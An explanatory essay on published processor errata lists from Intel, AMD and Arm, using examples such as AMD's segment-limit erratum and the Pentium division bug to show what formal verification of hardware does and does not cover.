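# What processor errata lists show about the limits of formal verification

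## What errata lists record and what a formal proof covers

An erratum is a design defect, published by the vendor, that makes a shipped processor deviate from its documented behaviour. Intel, AMD and Arm, which design most of the processors in today's computers and phones, each publish an errata list for each product. Intel calls this list a specification update, AMD a revision guide and Arm an errata notice. Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) observed that manufacturers discover tens or even hundreds of design errors in almost every modern processor after shipping it, and current lists are in that range. Intel (2026) listed 37 errata for its Core Series 3 processors in July 2026, and AMD (2025) listed 37 for its EPYC 9005 server processors in March 2025. Arm (2025) had listed 72 by September 2025 for the C1-Ultra, a processor core that it licenses to chipmakers.

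The same companies formally verify parts of their processors, which means they prove mathematically that a model of a design satisfies stated properties for every permitted input. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that most Intel processors of the preceding ten years contained formally verified components. A completed proof covers every permitted input, which no amount of testing can do for a design of this size, yet the companies still publish dozens of bugs per product.

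A processor can have errata even when engineers have formally verified parts of it, because errata and proofs refer to different documents. An erratum is a departure from the published manual. A proof compares a model of the chip, usually of one part, with a formal specification, which is the whole set of properties or the reference model that verification engineers have written. A bug can be in a part that nobody proved, or in a proved part whose formal specification differs from the manual.

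### How vendors define and describe an erratum

Intel defines errata as "design defects or errors" that may cause the processor to deviate from published specifications. AMD defines an erratum as "a deviation from the product's specification". Both definitions depend on the manual, so a vendor can resolve a mismatch by changing either the chip or the manual. Intel's document has separate headings for specification changes, specification clarifications and documentation changes, and Intel notes there that it may address some outstanding issues through the documentation. All three headings were empty in the July 2026 edition.

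An erratum also describes a flaw in the design rather than in an individual chip. Intel tells hardware and software developers to assume that every erratum documented for a stepping (one manufactured revision of a processor design) is present on all devices of that stepping. Errata lists leave out defects in individual chips, such as those caused by a speck of dust in the factory.

The three vendors use nearly the same fields:

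| Content | Intel specification update | AMD revision guide | Arm errata notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong, and when | Problem | Description | Description, Configurations affected, Conditions |
| Consequence for the user | Implication | Potential Effect on System | Implications |
| How to avoid it | Workaround | Suggested Workaround | Workaround |
| State of the repair | Status | Fix Planned | Status |

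A mild case from the Core Series 3 list illustrates the fields. Programmers use counters in the processor to measure how often an internal event occurs, such as a request to the last-level cache, the last store of recently used data before main memory. Under "Problem", Intel writes that two of these counters count double. The implication is that software sees twice the true value. Intel has identified no workaround, but adds that software may divide by two. The status is "No Fix", meaning Intel has no plans to repair the defect. The other codes are "Planned Fix", for errata that Intel may fix in a future stepping, and "Fixed", for those it has already repaired in hardware, firmware or software. Of the 37 entries, 36 are marked "No Fix". The exception is a system hang that occurs when several cores leave a low-power state together and their voltage rises too slowly.

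Arm assigns each entry a severity category. Category A is a critical error with no workaround, or only workarounds that Arm calls "impactful". Category B is a significant error, or a critical error with an acceptable workaround. Category C is a minor error. Categories A and B each have a "rare" variant for errors that Arm expects few systems to encounter, based on "analysis, verification and usage". Other Category A and B errors are likely to be common across systems and applications. The C1-Ultra notice of September 2025 contains 19 errata in Category B, 53 in Category C, and none in Category A or either rare variant.

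These categories reflect how serious a problem remains after mitigation. One Category B erratum in the C1-Ultra concerns a prefetcher, a circuit that fetches data before the program asks for it. An unprivileged program can make the prefetcher read memory that the program isn't allowed to read, leaving traces from which an attacker might recover a secret. The workaround is to switch the prefetcher off. If that were impossible, the same design mistake might have been in Category A. The Linux kernel documentation notes that a workaround in the operating system can turn a Category A erratum into a Category C one. A low category is therefore only weak evidence that the underlying mistake was small, and it doesn't indicate how hard the mistake was to find.

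### The path of a bug from source code to patch

Engineers write a processor's logic as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the logic does in each clock cycle. Kaivola and colleagues described this work at Intel around 2009, when a new design took over 500 engineers two to three years. The engineers divided each core into a few large blocks called clusters, each with a few hundred thousand lines of RTL. Most bugs enter while engineers are writing the RTL, through ordinary programming mistakes or misunderstandings between the people who write neighbouring blocks.

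Validation starts at the same time as the design. Its main tool is simulation, in which a program executes the RTL on chosen inputs and compares the outcome with a reference model, a separate and simpler description of what the hardware should do. Engineers list all the interesting scenarios they can think of, then run the design on random inputs biased towards those scenarios until they have hit most of them. They hope these inputs will also hit scenarios that nobody thought of. Kaivola and colleagues considered the method very powerful in practice, but it cannot try every input. A single instruction that combines two 80-bit floating-point numbers has 2<sup>160</sup> possible input pairs, about 10<sup>48</sup>.

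Formal verification runs alongside simulation, or occasionally replaces it for one block. When the team considers the design good enough, it sends the design to the factory for its first chips, a step called tape-out. The team then tests the manufactured chips, both before and after they go on sale, which is called post-silicon validation. At Intel, getting from tape-out to a production-quality design usually took nine to twelve months.

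Many bugs come to light only at this stage, mainly because simulation is so slow. A simulation of the full Core i7 ran at 2 to 3 clock cycles per second, whereas the finished processor launched at 2.66 billion. A single simulation would need 28 to 42 years to cover one second of the chip's running time. Intel used a large server farm, but all the cycles it simulated before tape-out added up to no more than a few minutes of running time on one processor. A bug that strikes on average once in 10<sup>12</sup> cycles would appear about every six minutes on silicon, while the whole simulation effort before tape-out might hit it once or miss it.

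These figures are from 2009, and engineers now also run designs on reprogrammable chips that imitate the hardware far faster than software does. According to *ISAAC* (2025), which proposes a verification system of this type, only extremely prolonged testing can expose the deepest bugs, and such testing is still impractical on normal schedules. Silicon is fast, but it is not an ideal place to look for bugs because engineers can no longer see or control its internal state. An internal error may take millions of cycles to affect a visible result, or a later operation may overwrite it first.

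A bug first found after tape-out is a silicon escape. It becomes an erratum only if the vendor doesn't repair it before the product goes on sale. Shipping with known bugs is normal. The first edition of the Core Series 3 list, from April 2026, already contained 33 of the 37 entries. An errata list therefore includes both bugs the vendor failed to find in time and bugs it found but decided to leave in the product, without distinguishing between them.

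A vendor has a few ways to repair a processor after selling it. Processors break program instructions into simple internal operations called microinstructions. For complex instructions they do this with a stored program, the microcode, which the vendor can patch when the machine starts. AMD used microcode patches in late 2025 to address a fault in RDSEED, an instruction that supplies random numbers for uses such as cryptography. On Zen 5 processors, the instruction's 16- and 32-bit forms frequently returned zero while signalling success, according to a comment in the software patch *x86/AMD*. That patch disabled RDSEED on machines that still lacked corrected microcode. In its security bulletin, AMD (2025) gave release dates in November and December 2025 for firmware that mitigates the fault on several product lines. Limonciello (2025), in *x86/CPU/AMD*, added newly corrected microcode versions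 to the table that the Linux kernel checks.

Fixing other bugs requires new hardware. In Arm's C1-Pro core, the matrix arithmetic unit can still be accessing memory after another processor has revoked its access, and so may overwrite the new owner's data. Trusted Firmware's *Advisory TFV-16 (CVE-2026-0995)* offers a firmware workaround for revisions of the core before r1p2; later revisions do not have the problem. A new revision seldom fixes every listed bug, though. In its November 2025 guide to the EPYC 9004 server processors, AMD (2025) lists 66 errata across two silicon revisions, 63 of which apply to both.

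### What a formal proof establishes

Every formal proof about hardware shows that a model satisfies certain properties under certain assumptions. The model is usually the RTL, which a program translates into logic gates. A property states what the design must or must not do, in a form that a tool can check. An assumption is a restriction on inputs or surroundings that the proof takes for granted. A successful proof shows only that the model satisfies the properties for every input the assumptions allow.

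A small example shows how much room this leaves. An arbiter is a circuit that shares one resource, say a memory port, between several users. Take one with two request inputs, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, and two grant outputs, *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>. The obvious danger is that both users receive the port at once, so the engineer writes the property

always ¬(*g*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *g*<sub>2</sub>),

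or in words, never two grants at once. Now suppose that through a mistake in the RTL both grant outputs are stuck at zero. The tool reports that the property holds for every possible sequence of requests, however long, and the tool is right. The arbiter never grants anything to anyone, and the chip that contains it does not work.

A few minutes of simulation would expose a bug this crude. But an arbiter that works normally until one particular sequence of forty requests makes it stop granting also satisfies the property, and simulation may well miss that bug. The engineer also needs to specify that every request eventually receives a grant. She could not have learned from the successful proof that this property was missing.

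The same circuit illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose the design copies each request to the matching grant, *g*<sub>1</sub> = *r*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> = *r*<sub>2</sub>, and the engineer assumes that the two users never request the port at the same moment. The proof of "never two grants" then succeeds, but if both users do request the port at once on the real chip, both get it. A don't-care is a case in which the specification permits any result, so a proof checks nothing there. If the engineer declares the grants irrelevant during the reset cycle, a neighbouring block that reads them in that cycle may get wrong values without violating the specification. A bounded proof covers only a fixed number of clock cycles from the starting state. A proof bounded at 100 cycles will succeed even if the arbiter fails when an internal counter overflows after 256 cycles.

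Proofs about real processors follow this pattern on a larger scale. For the arithmetic of the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues proved for each microinstruction a statement of the form

*D* ∧ *D*<sub>E</sub> ∧ *D*<sub>I</sub> ⇒ *wb* = *spec*(*op*, *src*).

Here *op* is the operation, *src* is its input data and *wb* is the result that the circuit writes back. The function *spec* is the engineers' formal definition of the right answer. The left side lists the constraints under which the claim holds: *D* contains the basic ones, *D*<sub>E</sub> those that concern the surrounding blocks and *D*<sub>I</sub> those that concern the inside of the block itself. The tool simulates the circuit with symbols in place of ones and zeros, so a single run yields a formula for the result that is valid for all the inputs it covers, without trying the 2<sup>160</sup> input pairs individually. It then compares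 this formula with *spec*. If *spec* contains the same mistake as the circuit, the comparison succeeds. Kaivola and colleagues also note that the real target was often looser than strict equality, because some results were partly undefined.

Proofs of this last type, called datapath proofs, show that a circuit computes the right value for all operands, typically in arithmetic. In property checking, as in the arbiter example, a tool tests individual statements about how control logic behaves over time. Equivalence checking shows that two descriptions of the same circuit always behave alike, for example the RTL and the transistor-level schematics that engineers derive from it. It catches mistakes in translation, but not bugs in the RTL that the schematics reproduce.

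### Bugs that are missing from the lists

The largest omission from errata lists is the bugs that simulation or proof catches before tape-out, so a list records the failures of verification and none of its successes. The lists also omit bugs that reach silicon but that the vendor fixes before sale. Kaivola and colleagues reported three such bugs in the formally verified cluster of the Core i7, all of which Intel had to fix before the design reached production quality.

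Vendors later remove other entries, under rules that differ between them. AMD says that it has deleted errata resolved from early revisions of a processor, and that it may have deleted or renumbered errata it has "reconsidered", a term it does not define. Readers cannot count these deletions from gaps in the numbering, because AMD also skips the numbers of errata that do not affect the product family. Intel keeps an erratum on the list for the product's lifetime, or until the relevant stepping is no longer commercially available, and then moves it to an archive that is available on request.

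Arm says its C1-Ultra notice contains all known errata since r0p0, the first release of the core, and it keeps errata in the notice after a later revision fixes them. AMD deletes such errata, so the two companies' totals are not directly comparable. Revision r1p0 fixed 24 of the 72 errata in the C1-Ultra notice, which would list 48 under AMD's practice. Repetition inflates totals, because a bug that several products share gets an entry in each of their lists. *RemembERR*, a database of Intel and AMD errata from 2008 to 2022, reduced 2,563 entries to 1,128 distinct bugs.

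Vendors may also know of a bug for some time before they publish it. AMD added six errata to the EPYC 9004 guide in November 2025, ten months after the same erratum numbers appeared in the first public edition of the EPYC 9005 guide. AMD may have established only later that the older chips shared these defects. With security flaws, the delay is deliberate. On 11 September 2025, the day after the C1-Ultra notice appeared, Arm reserved an identifier in the public register of vulnerabilities for a flaw that may let software write to resources that belong to a more privileged level of the system. Arm's notice about the flaw, *CVE-2025-10263* (2026), came out almost nine months later, on 9 June 2026. It lists more than a dozen cores, from the Cortex-A76, announced in 2018, to the C1-Ultra.

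Errata lists leave out the bugs that nobody has found yet. Their number is unknown, but the growth of the lists shows that there are many when a list is first published. The C1-Ultra notice contained no errata in February 2024, 25 at the end of August, 47 in January 2025 and 72 in September 2025. AMD (2025) first released a guide to further EPYC 9005 models in January 2025, and the July edition records nine additions in March, four in May and six in July. Of the 66 errata in the EPYC 9004 guide, AMD added 23 in November 2025, almost three years after the first public edition. A short list for a new processor is weak evidence of its quality, since it may only mean that few people have used the processor for long.

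### Why an entry seldom reveals the cause

Errata lists are written for people who have to build systems and write software around the defects, so the entries give the symptom and the remedy. None of the 37 entries in the Core Series 3 list explains how the bug got past Intel's checks. AMD's erratum 1566 for the EPYC 9005 is an extreme example of how little detail an entry can give. It concerns a shortcut the processor uses to track the stack pointer, the register that holds the address of a program's current working storage. The description repeats the title, saying that this tracking "may yield incorrect results", and AMD gives the effect as "Unpredictable system behavior". When a bug depends on a rare coincidence inside the machine, vendors use set phrases, such as "unusual micro-architectural conditions" at Arm and "a highly specific and detailed set of internal timing conditions" at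 AMD.

An entry occasionally contains a clue to how the bug was found. Intel says it has seen one USB fault only in a synthetic test environment. One title in the C1-Ultra notice, "Hang: Test hanging as two LD instructions having the same uid", looks like it was copied unedited from an internal bug report. Such clues point to the test that found the bug but don't explain why earlier checks missed it.

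Arm's erratum 3658374 is one of the few entries that describe the mistake in the processor's source code, or RTL. It concerns a register field that controls the priority of interrupts for virtual machines. Arm's architecture, the published definition of how its processors behave, specifies one copy of this field, shared by the processor's two security states, Secure and Non-secure. Arm writes that the RTL "erroneously" implements two registers, one for each state. Software that writes the field in one state and reads it in the other may therefore read the wrong value.

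Even this doesn't show how the bug got past verification. Perhaps nobody had written a property that compared the field across the two security states, or somebody had but believed, like the designer, that there should be two copies, in which case a proof would have confirmed the mistake. The property may have been correct but proved under the assumption that the security state stays constant between the write and the read. Or the property may have been correct and the proof unfinished when the design went to the factory. The published entry fits all four explanations equally well, so an errata list alone rarely shows whether a bug violated a written property or fell where no property existed. Finding out requires an account by people who knew both the bug and the proof, and Kaivola and colleagues gave one for each of the bugs that their own proofs had missed.

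## Which bugs the published lists contain

An errata list shows which parts of a processor the surviving bugs are in, but rarely how they escaped detection. Intel's July 2026 list for the Core Series 3 (internally named Wildcat Lake) and AMD's March 2025 list for the EPYC 9005 server processors are easy to compare because each contains 37 errata. Most of the 74 entries concern connections to other devices, the counters that programmers use to measure performance, or virtualization, which lets one machine run several operating systems at once. Two entries, both on AMD's list, describe wrong results from ordinary instructions, and none of the 74 describes a fault in the circuits that add, multiply or divide.

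Each erratum appears once in this table, under its main subject:

| Subject | Intel Core Series 3 | AMD EPYC 9005 |
|---|---|---|
| Links to devices (USB at Intel; PCIe, CXL and SATA at AMD) | 9 | 7 |
| Performance counters and sampling | 7 | 13 |
| Virtualization and I/O remapping | 6 | 5 |
| Tracing and debugging | 5 | 0 |
| Electrical behaviour, power and bus timing | 5 | 1 |
| Exceptions, locking and modified code | 4 | 2 |
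| Reporting of hardware errors | 0 | 6 |
| Accelerators and timers | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong results from ordinary instructions | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 37 | 37 |

Some entries could go in more than one row. One Intel erratum, about event counts missing from a record of recent branches, fits under both tracing and performance counting. The numbers also depend on how finely each vendor divides its errata. Intel covers two faulty cache counters with one erratum, while AMD lists nine errata for a single sampling mechanism. Differences of a few entries between the columns therefore mean little.

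### Intel's list for the Core Series 3

USB accounts for nine entries, more than any other subject. In several, the USB controller falls behind when many devices are busy, and a device loses packets. Intel has seen one of these faults only when two cameras on the same hub both stream at 1080p or higher. The second camera's picture then sometimes breaks up. In another erratum, the controller may send 15 signal bursts while setting up a connection, although the USB standard requires 16. The device at the other end needs to detect only two, so the connection still works. The fault may matter to a manufacturer that runs the official compliance tests, because three of them check for all 16 bursts.

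Much of the list is similarly mild. For eight errata, Intel either knows of no functional consequence or has not seen the fault with any commercially available software or system. It has seen a ninth only in an artificial test. Other entries are worse, including two related to supply voltage that can hang the whole machine.

Bugs in performance counters and tracing make up about a third of the list. These features record how programs run, and a program usually computes the right result even when the record is wrong. For example, a counter for certain vector multiplications may miss one kind of them, but Intel reports no fault in the multiplications themselves.

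The virtualization errata are harder to dismiss because they concern the boundary between one customer's software and another's. A hypervisor is a program that controls virtual machines, called guests. When a guest does something the hypervisor is set to handle, the processor has to stop the guest and hand over control. In one erratum, a guest that reads a particular interrupt register may receive a stored value instead of being stopped. This happens only if the hypervisor has switched two virtualization features on and two others off. These four features can be set in 16 combinations, and a test would have to read this register and many others under each one.

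Two more entries in this group concern I/O remapping, the hardware that controls which parts of memory a device can access. The hardware fails to check that certain reserved bits are zero. This causes no problems on the current chip, but software that sets those bits by mistake may fail on a future processor that does check them.

The entry that comes closest to a wrong computation concerns an accelerator that decompresses data. Software can tell the accelerator to drop some bits at the start of its input and ignore some at the end. The erratum requires that these two numbers add up to the entire input,

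*drop* + *ignore* = 8 × *size*,

with *size* in bytes, so that nothing is left to decompress. The accelerator handles this odd request correctly and discards the input. If its output buffer also overflows during the same operation, however, it may record a wrong number of completed bytes. Software then continues the job from a wrong position, and the next operation may produce an incorrect result. The fault is in the bookkeeping between two operations, and Intel reports none in the decompression method itself.

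Seventeen of the 37 errata lie outside the circuits that execute program instructions. Nine concern USB, five concern electrical behaviour and power, two concern I/O remapping and one concerns the accelerator. Even a complete proof about instruction execution could not have found them.

### Wrong results on AMD's lists

AMD's guide to the EPYC 9005 is similar in most respects. Thirteen of its errata concern performance measurement. Nine of those concern Instruction Based Sampling, which tags an occasional instruction and records what happens to it inside the processor. For instance, a sample that reports a miss in the instruction cache always reports a miss in a second cache too, whether or not there was one. Another six errata concern how the processor reports hardware errors. For example, if two errors occur in the instruction cache at once, the processor may report only the less severe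 one.

Three of AMD's errata in effect withdraw a feature. In one, the processor advertises a timeout for memory attached over CXL, a link for memory and accelerators, but AMD states that the processor doesn't support it and offers no workaround. Such an entry is little evidence of how good the testing was, since AMD may have known for a long time that the feature would not be ready.

Errata 1566 and 1567 make AMD's list more worrying than Intel's. Erratum 1566, the stack-pointer entry mentioned earlier, affects instructions that add to or subtract from the pointer, which programs do at almost every function call. The processor tracks the pointer separately so that later instructions need not wait for each result, and this tracking may produce a wrong value. The result of an addition is then wrong, although nothing in the entry indicates a fault in the adder. Erratum 1567 affects two instructions,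 one that compares two strings of bytes and one that searches a string for a given byte. The instruction's state may become corrupted while it runs. For both errata, AMD lists the effect as unpredictable system behaviour and says that system software may contain a workaround.

Both recur in the July 2025 guide to the EPYC 9005 models with Zen 5c cores, which lists 45 errata (AMD, 2025). In November 2025, AMD added two more of this type to the guide to the previous generation, the EPYC 9004. In one, the processor may read an outdated value of the stack pointer when an instruction refers to it through a particular encoding. In the other, the upper half of a vector register may end up as zeros when a program fills the lower half with one instruction and the upper half with the next.

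All four of these bugs concern getting the right data to the right place at the right time, as do other errata that involve arithmetic hardware. *ISAAC* quotes one from Intel's 12th-generation Core processors, in which the processor may save the data pointer of its older floating-point unit incorrectly. This pointer holds an operand's address, so the erratum doesn't concern the calculation itself. The matrix arithmetic unit in Arm's C1-Pro, mentioned earlier, may write to memory after losing the right to do so, but Arm doesn't describe its products and sums as wrong. The entries described earlier from Arm's C1-Ultra notice concern prefetching, an interrupt register and a hang between two loads. They are only three of 72 and aren't a random sample, so they add little evidence.

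### Five conditions at once

Few of the listed bugs occur every time a program uses the affected feature. AMD's erratum 1499, on the EPYC 9005 list, is unusually explicit about what must happen before the bug occurs.

Programs for AMD and Intel processors can divide memory into segments. The segment that holds a program's instructions has a limit, and the processor must raise a fault if the program tries to execute anything beyond it. Because of the bug, the processor may raise this fault for a program that has stayed inside its segment. AMD gives five conditions:

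1. The program uses a non-flat memory model, which means that it really does divide memory into segments. In the flat model, one segment covers everything.
2. A conditional branch, an instruction that either jumps elsewhere or lets the program continue with the next instruction, stands at the end of the code segment.
3. Continuing with the next instruction would take the program past the limit.
4. The processor correctly predicts that the program will jump.
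5. The destination of the jump is inside the limit.

The program jumps back into its segment and never crosses the limit, yet it may receive a fault for crossing it. The fourth condition, that the processor must predict the branch correctly, is the strangest. AMD doesn't explain the mechanism, but presumably the processor checks the address after the branch in advance and then fails to discard the result. After a wrong prediction, it would discard all the work that followed from the prediction, which might also remove the false fault.

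AMD expects no effect on real systems, because properly written code doesn't end a segment with a conditional branch. Current operating systems also use the flat model almost exclusively. These are good reasons for leaving the bug unrepaired, and they suggest why tests could miss it. An engineer testing the segment limit will naturally write a program that runs past the end and confirm that the fault arrives. The faulty chip can pass that test, because the bug makes it raise the fault too often. To expose the bug, a test program has to come as close as possible to the limit without crossing it, and run its last branch often enough for the processor to learn to predict it.

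Random testing has a different difficulty, which is that it rarely meets all of a bug's conditions at once. If five independent conditions each hold in one random test out of 20, all five hold together in one test out of 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million. The odds would be somewhat better for erratum 1499, because its second condition nearly implies its third. But a test generator that always uses the flat model will never trigger the bug.

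A formal proof could cover the combination even if no one had thought of it. The engineers would need a model that contains both the branch predictor and the limit check, and a property stating that a limit fault occurs only when the program actually crosses the limit. The converse property, that every crossing causes a fault, protects against misbehaving programs, but the bug does not violate it.

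### A database of 1,128 errata

Two lists are a small sample, but researchers have examined many more. Errata were already numerous in the mid-2000s, when Intel's list for the Core 2 Duo family had 129 entries. Sarangi and colleagues observed in 2007 that vendors had so far focused their efforts against design errors mostly on validation and testing. Over the following years, several research groups read errata lists because they wanted to add small programmable detectors to processors. A vendor could load these detectors after sale with the signature of a newly discovered bug.

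The most systematic collection is *RemembERR*, built at ETH Zürich and released in 2022. It covers the first 12 generations of Intel Core processors and the AMD processor families since 2008. The researchers removed duplicates by using a program to find similar titles and then checking by hand. This reduced Intel's 2,057 entries to 743 distinct bugs and AMD's 506 to 385. On average, each distinct Intel bug had appeared about 2.8 times in Intel's documents, and each distinct AMD bug about 1.3 times in AMD's. *ISAAC* reports over 2,600 Intel and AMD errata, which probably includes duplicates too, because it is close to *RemembERR*'s total of 2,563 before deduplication.

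The researchers then classified each bug by its triggers (the events needed to provoke it), its contexts (the operating modes in which it occurs) and its effects (what an observer can see). In erratum 1499, for instance, one could call the branch a trigger, the non-flat memory model a context and the false fault an effect. All the triggers must occur together to provoke the bug, but a tester needs to notice only one of the effects.

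Each of the three has a hierarchy of categories, from the vendor's exact wording up to broad classes, with 60 categories at the middle level. Two researchers independently labelled all the errata, using a program that highlighted relevant phrases. They agreed on more than 80 percent of the labels at first and settled the rest over seven rounds of discussion. Each researcher spent about 30 hours on the work. Both could still have misread an entry in the same way, particularly one as terse as AMD's 1566, but the *RemembERR* release includes the annotated data and the code, so others can check the labels.

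Forty-nine percent of the errata need at least two different types of trigger. A test that exercises one feature at a time will miss these bugs even if it exercises every feature. The share that needs more than one trigger is probably higher, because the 49 percent excludes errata that need two triggers of the same type. The researchers also had only the published descriptions, and vendors often leave conditions out of those. AMD's set phrase about internal timing conditions, for example, plainly stands for several triggers without naming any of them.

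The most frequent triggers at both companies were writes to configuration registers, changes between power states, and power throttling, in which the processor slows itself down to limit heat or consumption. Power management is difficult to test because a power event can interrupt almost anything else the chip is doing and has to work correctly in each case. Software often has to write to a configuration register to switch on an optional feature, so a bug in that feature may have a configuration write among its triggers. The high count for configuration writes may therefore mean that many bugs are in optional features, rather than that the registers are badly designed.

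Another published finding is doubtful. *RemembERR* reports that over two-thirds of errata occur in virtual-machine guests or require System Management Mode, a special mode for firmware. In the two lists examined here, only four of Intel's 37 errata need a virtual-machine guest and none mentions System Management Mode, while at most five of AMD's 37 involve virtualization. Processors may have changed since 2022, but hardly enough to explain the difference. The figure may refer only to errata whose descriptions name a special operating mode, so it is not safe to use as a share of all errata.

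The researchers also found that vendors suggested no workaround for 35.9 percent of the Intel errata and 28.1 percent of the AMD errata. On the Core Series 3 list, Intel offers neither a workaround nor any advice for 26 of the 37 entries, or 70 percent. Many entries on that list describe bugs too minor to be worth a workaround, such as a counter that runs slightly low, so the larger share doesn't necessarily mean that the newer bugs are worse.

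### Bugs that pass from one generation to the next

Some bugs in the *RemembERR* database persisted across 11 processor generations. Vendors reuse large parts of a design in the next product, which then contains the same bugs.

AMD's recent guides show this on a smaller scale. Of the 37 errata on the EPYC 9005 list of March 2025, 11 appear under the same number in the AMD guide to the older EPYC 9004. Two more appear there with the same title but a different number, one about CXL registers that lose their contents in a restart and one about false reports of CXL errors. So at least 13 of the 37, about a third, seem to exist in both generations. The differing numbers show why *RemembERR* had to compare titles.

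Only three of the 13 were on the EPYC 9004 list by May 2023. AMD added the other ten in November 2025, after listing them for the newer processors, so the lists don't establish that AMD knowingly copied all 13. If AMD found those ten in the newer processors first, years of customer use had not exposed them in the older product.

Erratum 1155, one of the three that AMD did publish early, is typical of bugs carried into a new product. Under certain virtualization settings, devices that access memory in a narrow range of addresses receive an error. System software can avoid the bug by leaving four gigabytes of addresses unused, a negligible loss on a machine that can address thousands of gigabytes. AMD plans no fix. When a vendor deliberately carries a bug like this into a new product, the entry on the new list reflects a business decision, not a failure of the new product's verification.

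### Why so few errata concern arithmetic

Two things could explain the shortage of arithmetic errata. The first is that formal verification works. Arithmetic suits it unusually well, because the right answer has a short, exact definition and the circuit computes it from a few inputs. Intel had formally verified the arithmetic of the Core i7 by 2009, as Kaivola and colleagues reported. If proof removes arithmetic bugs and engineers seldom apply it to USB controllers, the lists should look roughly as they do.

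The second explanation doesn't depend on formal proof. Every program adds and multiplies, so a frequent arithmetic fault will show up within minutes on the first chips, and the vendor will repair it before the product goes on sale. A fault in a performance counter may take months to surface, and even a vendor that finds it early can sell the chip anyway, because few buyers care. Intel's list supports this explanation, since most of the errata were in the first edition and Intel has left almost all of them unrepaired. On this view, the lists show which bugs vendors are willing to sell, but little about where designers make mistakes.

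Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Programs adjust the stack pointer constantly, so erratum 1566 should not exist if heavy use were enough to expose a bug before sale. Perhaps the tracking fails only under rare internal conditions, or perhaps AMD found the bug in time and accepted it because system software could work around it. The entry doesn't include the reason. Either way, the bug shows that programs can use an instruction often without often triggering every internal situation in which it can run.

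Heavy use exposes a bug only if somebody can recognize the wrong result, which was difficult with RDSEED, the random-number instruction that failed on AMD's Zen 5 processors. TechSpot reports that an engineer at Meta discovered in mid-October 2025 that it was returning bad values. The first public list for the EPYC 9005, one of the affected products, was then nine months old. According to Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-7055*, the report became public through the Linux kernel mailing list, bypassing AMD's own disclosure process. The affected forms of the instruction returned zero far too often. But zero is a legitimate random number, and a correct 16-bit generator returns it about once in 65,536 calls, so a tester has to count zeros over many calls to detect the fault. The 64-bit form worked correctly, so software that used only that form was unaffected.

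The same difficulty applies to rare arithmetic bugs. Suppose a multiplier gives a wrong answer for exactly one pair of 32-bit inputs out of 2<sup>64</sup>. A processor that tried one random pair per cycle at 2.66 billion cycles per second would need about 220 years on average to hit it, so testing the first chips would almost certainly not reveal the bug. A million such processors in customers' hands would hit it roughly every two hours, but hardly anyone checks a processor's multiplications, and a user who did notice a strange result would probably blame the software. Everyday use can therefore explain why the lists contain no frequent arithmetic bugs, but it cannot rule out rare ones, whereas a proof can. If engineers had not proved the multiplier correct, the list would look the same whether or not the multiplier contained such a bug.

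A simpler reason to expect most errata outside arithmetic is that most of a modern processor isn't arithmetic. In the blog essay *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015*, Luu argued that processors had become more complex and therefore harder to test, and that hardware virtualization in particular was complicated enough to create serious bugs that would not otherwise exist. Luu also thought that Intel appeared to be cutting back on validation, but this is an outsider's impression, and the point about complexity doesn't depend on it. Virtualization and I/O remapping account for 11 of the 74 errata on the two lists. Unlike a multiplier, which mostly has to produce the right product, these features have to work in combination with interrupts, memory protection, debugging and one another.

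Everyday use and buyers' tolerance explain more of what is on the lists than proof does, including the many faulty counters and the bugs that vendors don't intend to fix. Proof explains only the absence of rare arithmetic bugs, and the lists are poor evidence for this because such bugs could stay hidden anyway. The two explanations can also work together, since a vendor that proves its multipliers correct can use more of its simulation time on the rest of the chip. Measuring what proof contributes would require counting the bugs engineers found in a proved unit at each stage, including those they repaired before sale, and comparing that count with the count for a unit of similar difficulty that they had only simulated.

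## What Intel's formally verified execution unit still missed

Intel has published a partial count of this kind for one unit, the execution cluster of the Core i7, which carries out the data calculations for every microinstruction. Its engineers replaced most simulation of this cluster with formal proof, but formal verification still missed five bugs. Tests of the complete design caught two of them before tape-out. The other three reached silicon, but Intel fixed them before the design was ready for production, so none of the five is an erratum. Kaivola and colleagues attributed three to mistakes in the formal specification and two to proofs the team had not finished in time.

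### The division bug behind Intel's programme

Intel made proving arithmetic correct a priority because of a bug in the division circuit of the Pentium, its 1993 processor. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his Pentium computed 1/824633702441 incorrectly. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Intel had already found the fault in its own tests that May but considered it too trivial to count as an erratum. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, which cost it $475 million. The bug was one of 21 entries in Intel's 1995 errata list for the Pentium.

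The Pentium divides by a form of long division that works in base 4 and allows negative digits. With divisor *d* and partial remainder *p*, each step chooses a quotient digit *q* from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and then computes the next partial remainder

*p*′ = 4(*p* − *qd*).

A quotient digit that is slightly too large does no harm, because the next one can be negative. But the method works only while the remainder *p* stays between −(8/3)*d* and (8/3)*d*, where *d* is the divisor. To choose each digit *q* quickly, the processor looks it up in a table of 2,048 entries, using seven bits of *p* and four of *d*. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. If *p* is 2.6*d* and the table gives 0, the next remainder is 4(2.6 − 0)*d* = 10.4*d* instead of 4(2.6 − 2)*d* = 2.4*d*. That is outside the limits, and no later digits can correct the error. Only about one in nine billion random divisions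 reaches a faulty entry, and the error is usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit.

Intel blamed a faulty script that left out five entries when copying the table to the chip's circuitry. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, published in December 1994, also says five entries were inadvertently omitted. *Intel's $475 million error* points to a different cause. Its author read the table off the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of which have no effect. All 16 lie along one edge of the table, where the designers seem to have placed a boundary 1/8 too low. The processor looks up *p* from an estimate that can be slightly too small, and the designers had to shift some boundaries to allow for this, but not that one. A copying error is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so a mathematical mistake is the more convincing explanation.

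The cause matters because different proofs would catch different mistakes. Trying to prove that the chip contains the intended table would expose a copying error, but the proof would succeed if the intended table were wrong. Trying to prove that the circuit divides correctly would expose either mistake. Edelman, in a mathematical analysis of the bug, mentions a check of the second kind. Bryant, a computer scientist, had used binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing logical formulas, to check that a division table always keeps the remainder within its limits. Edelman was not sure the check could be applied directly to the Pentium chip.

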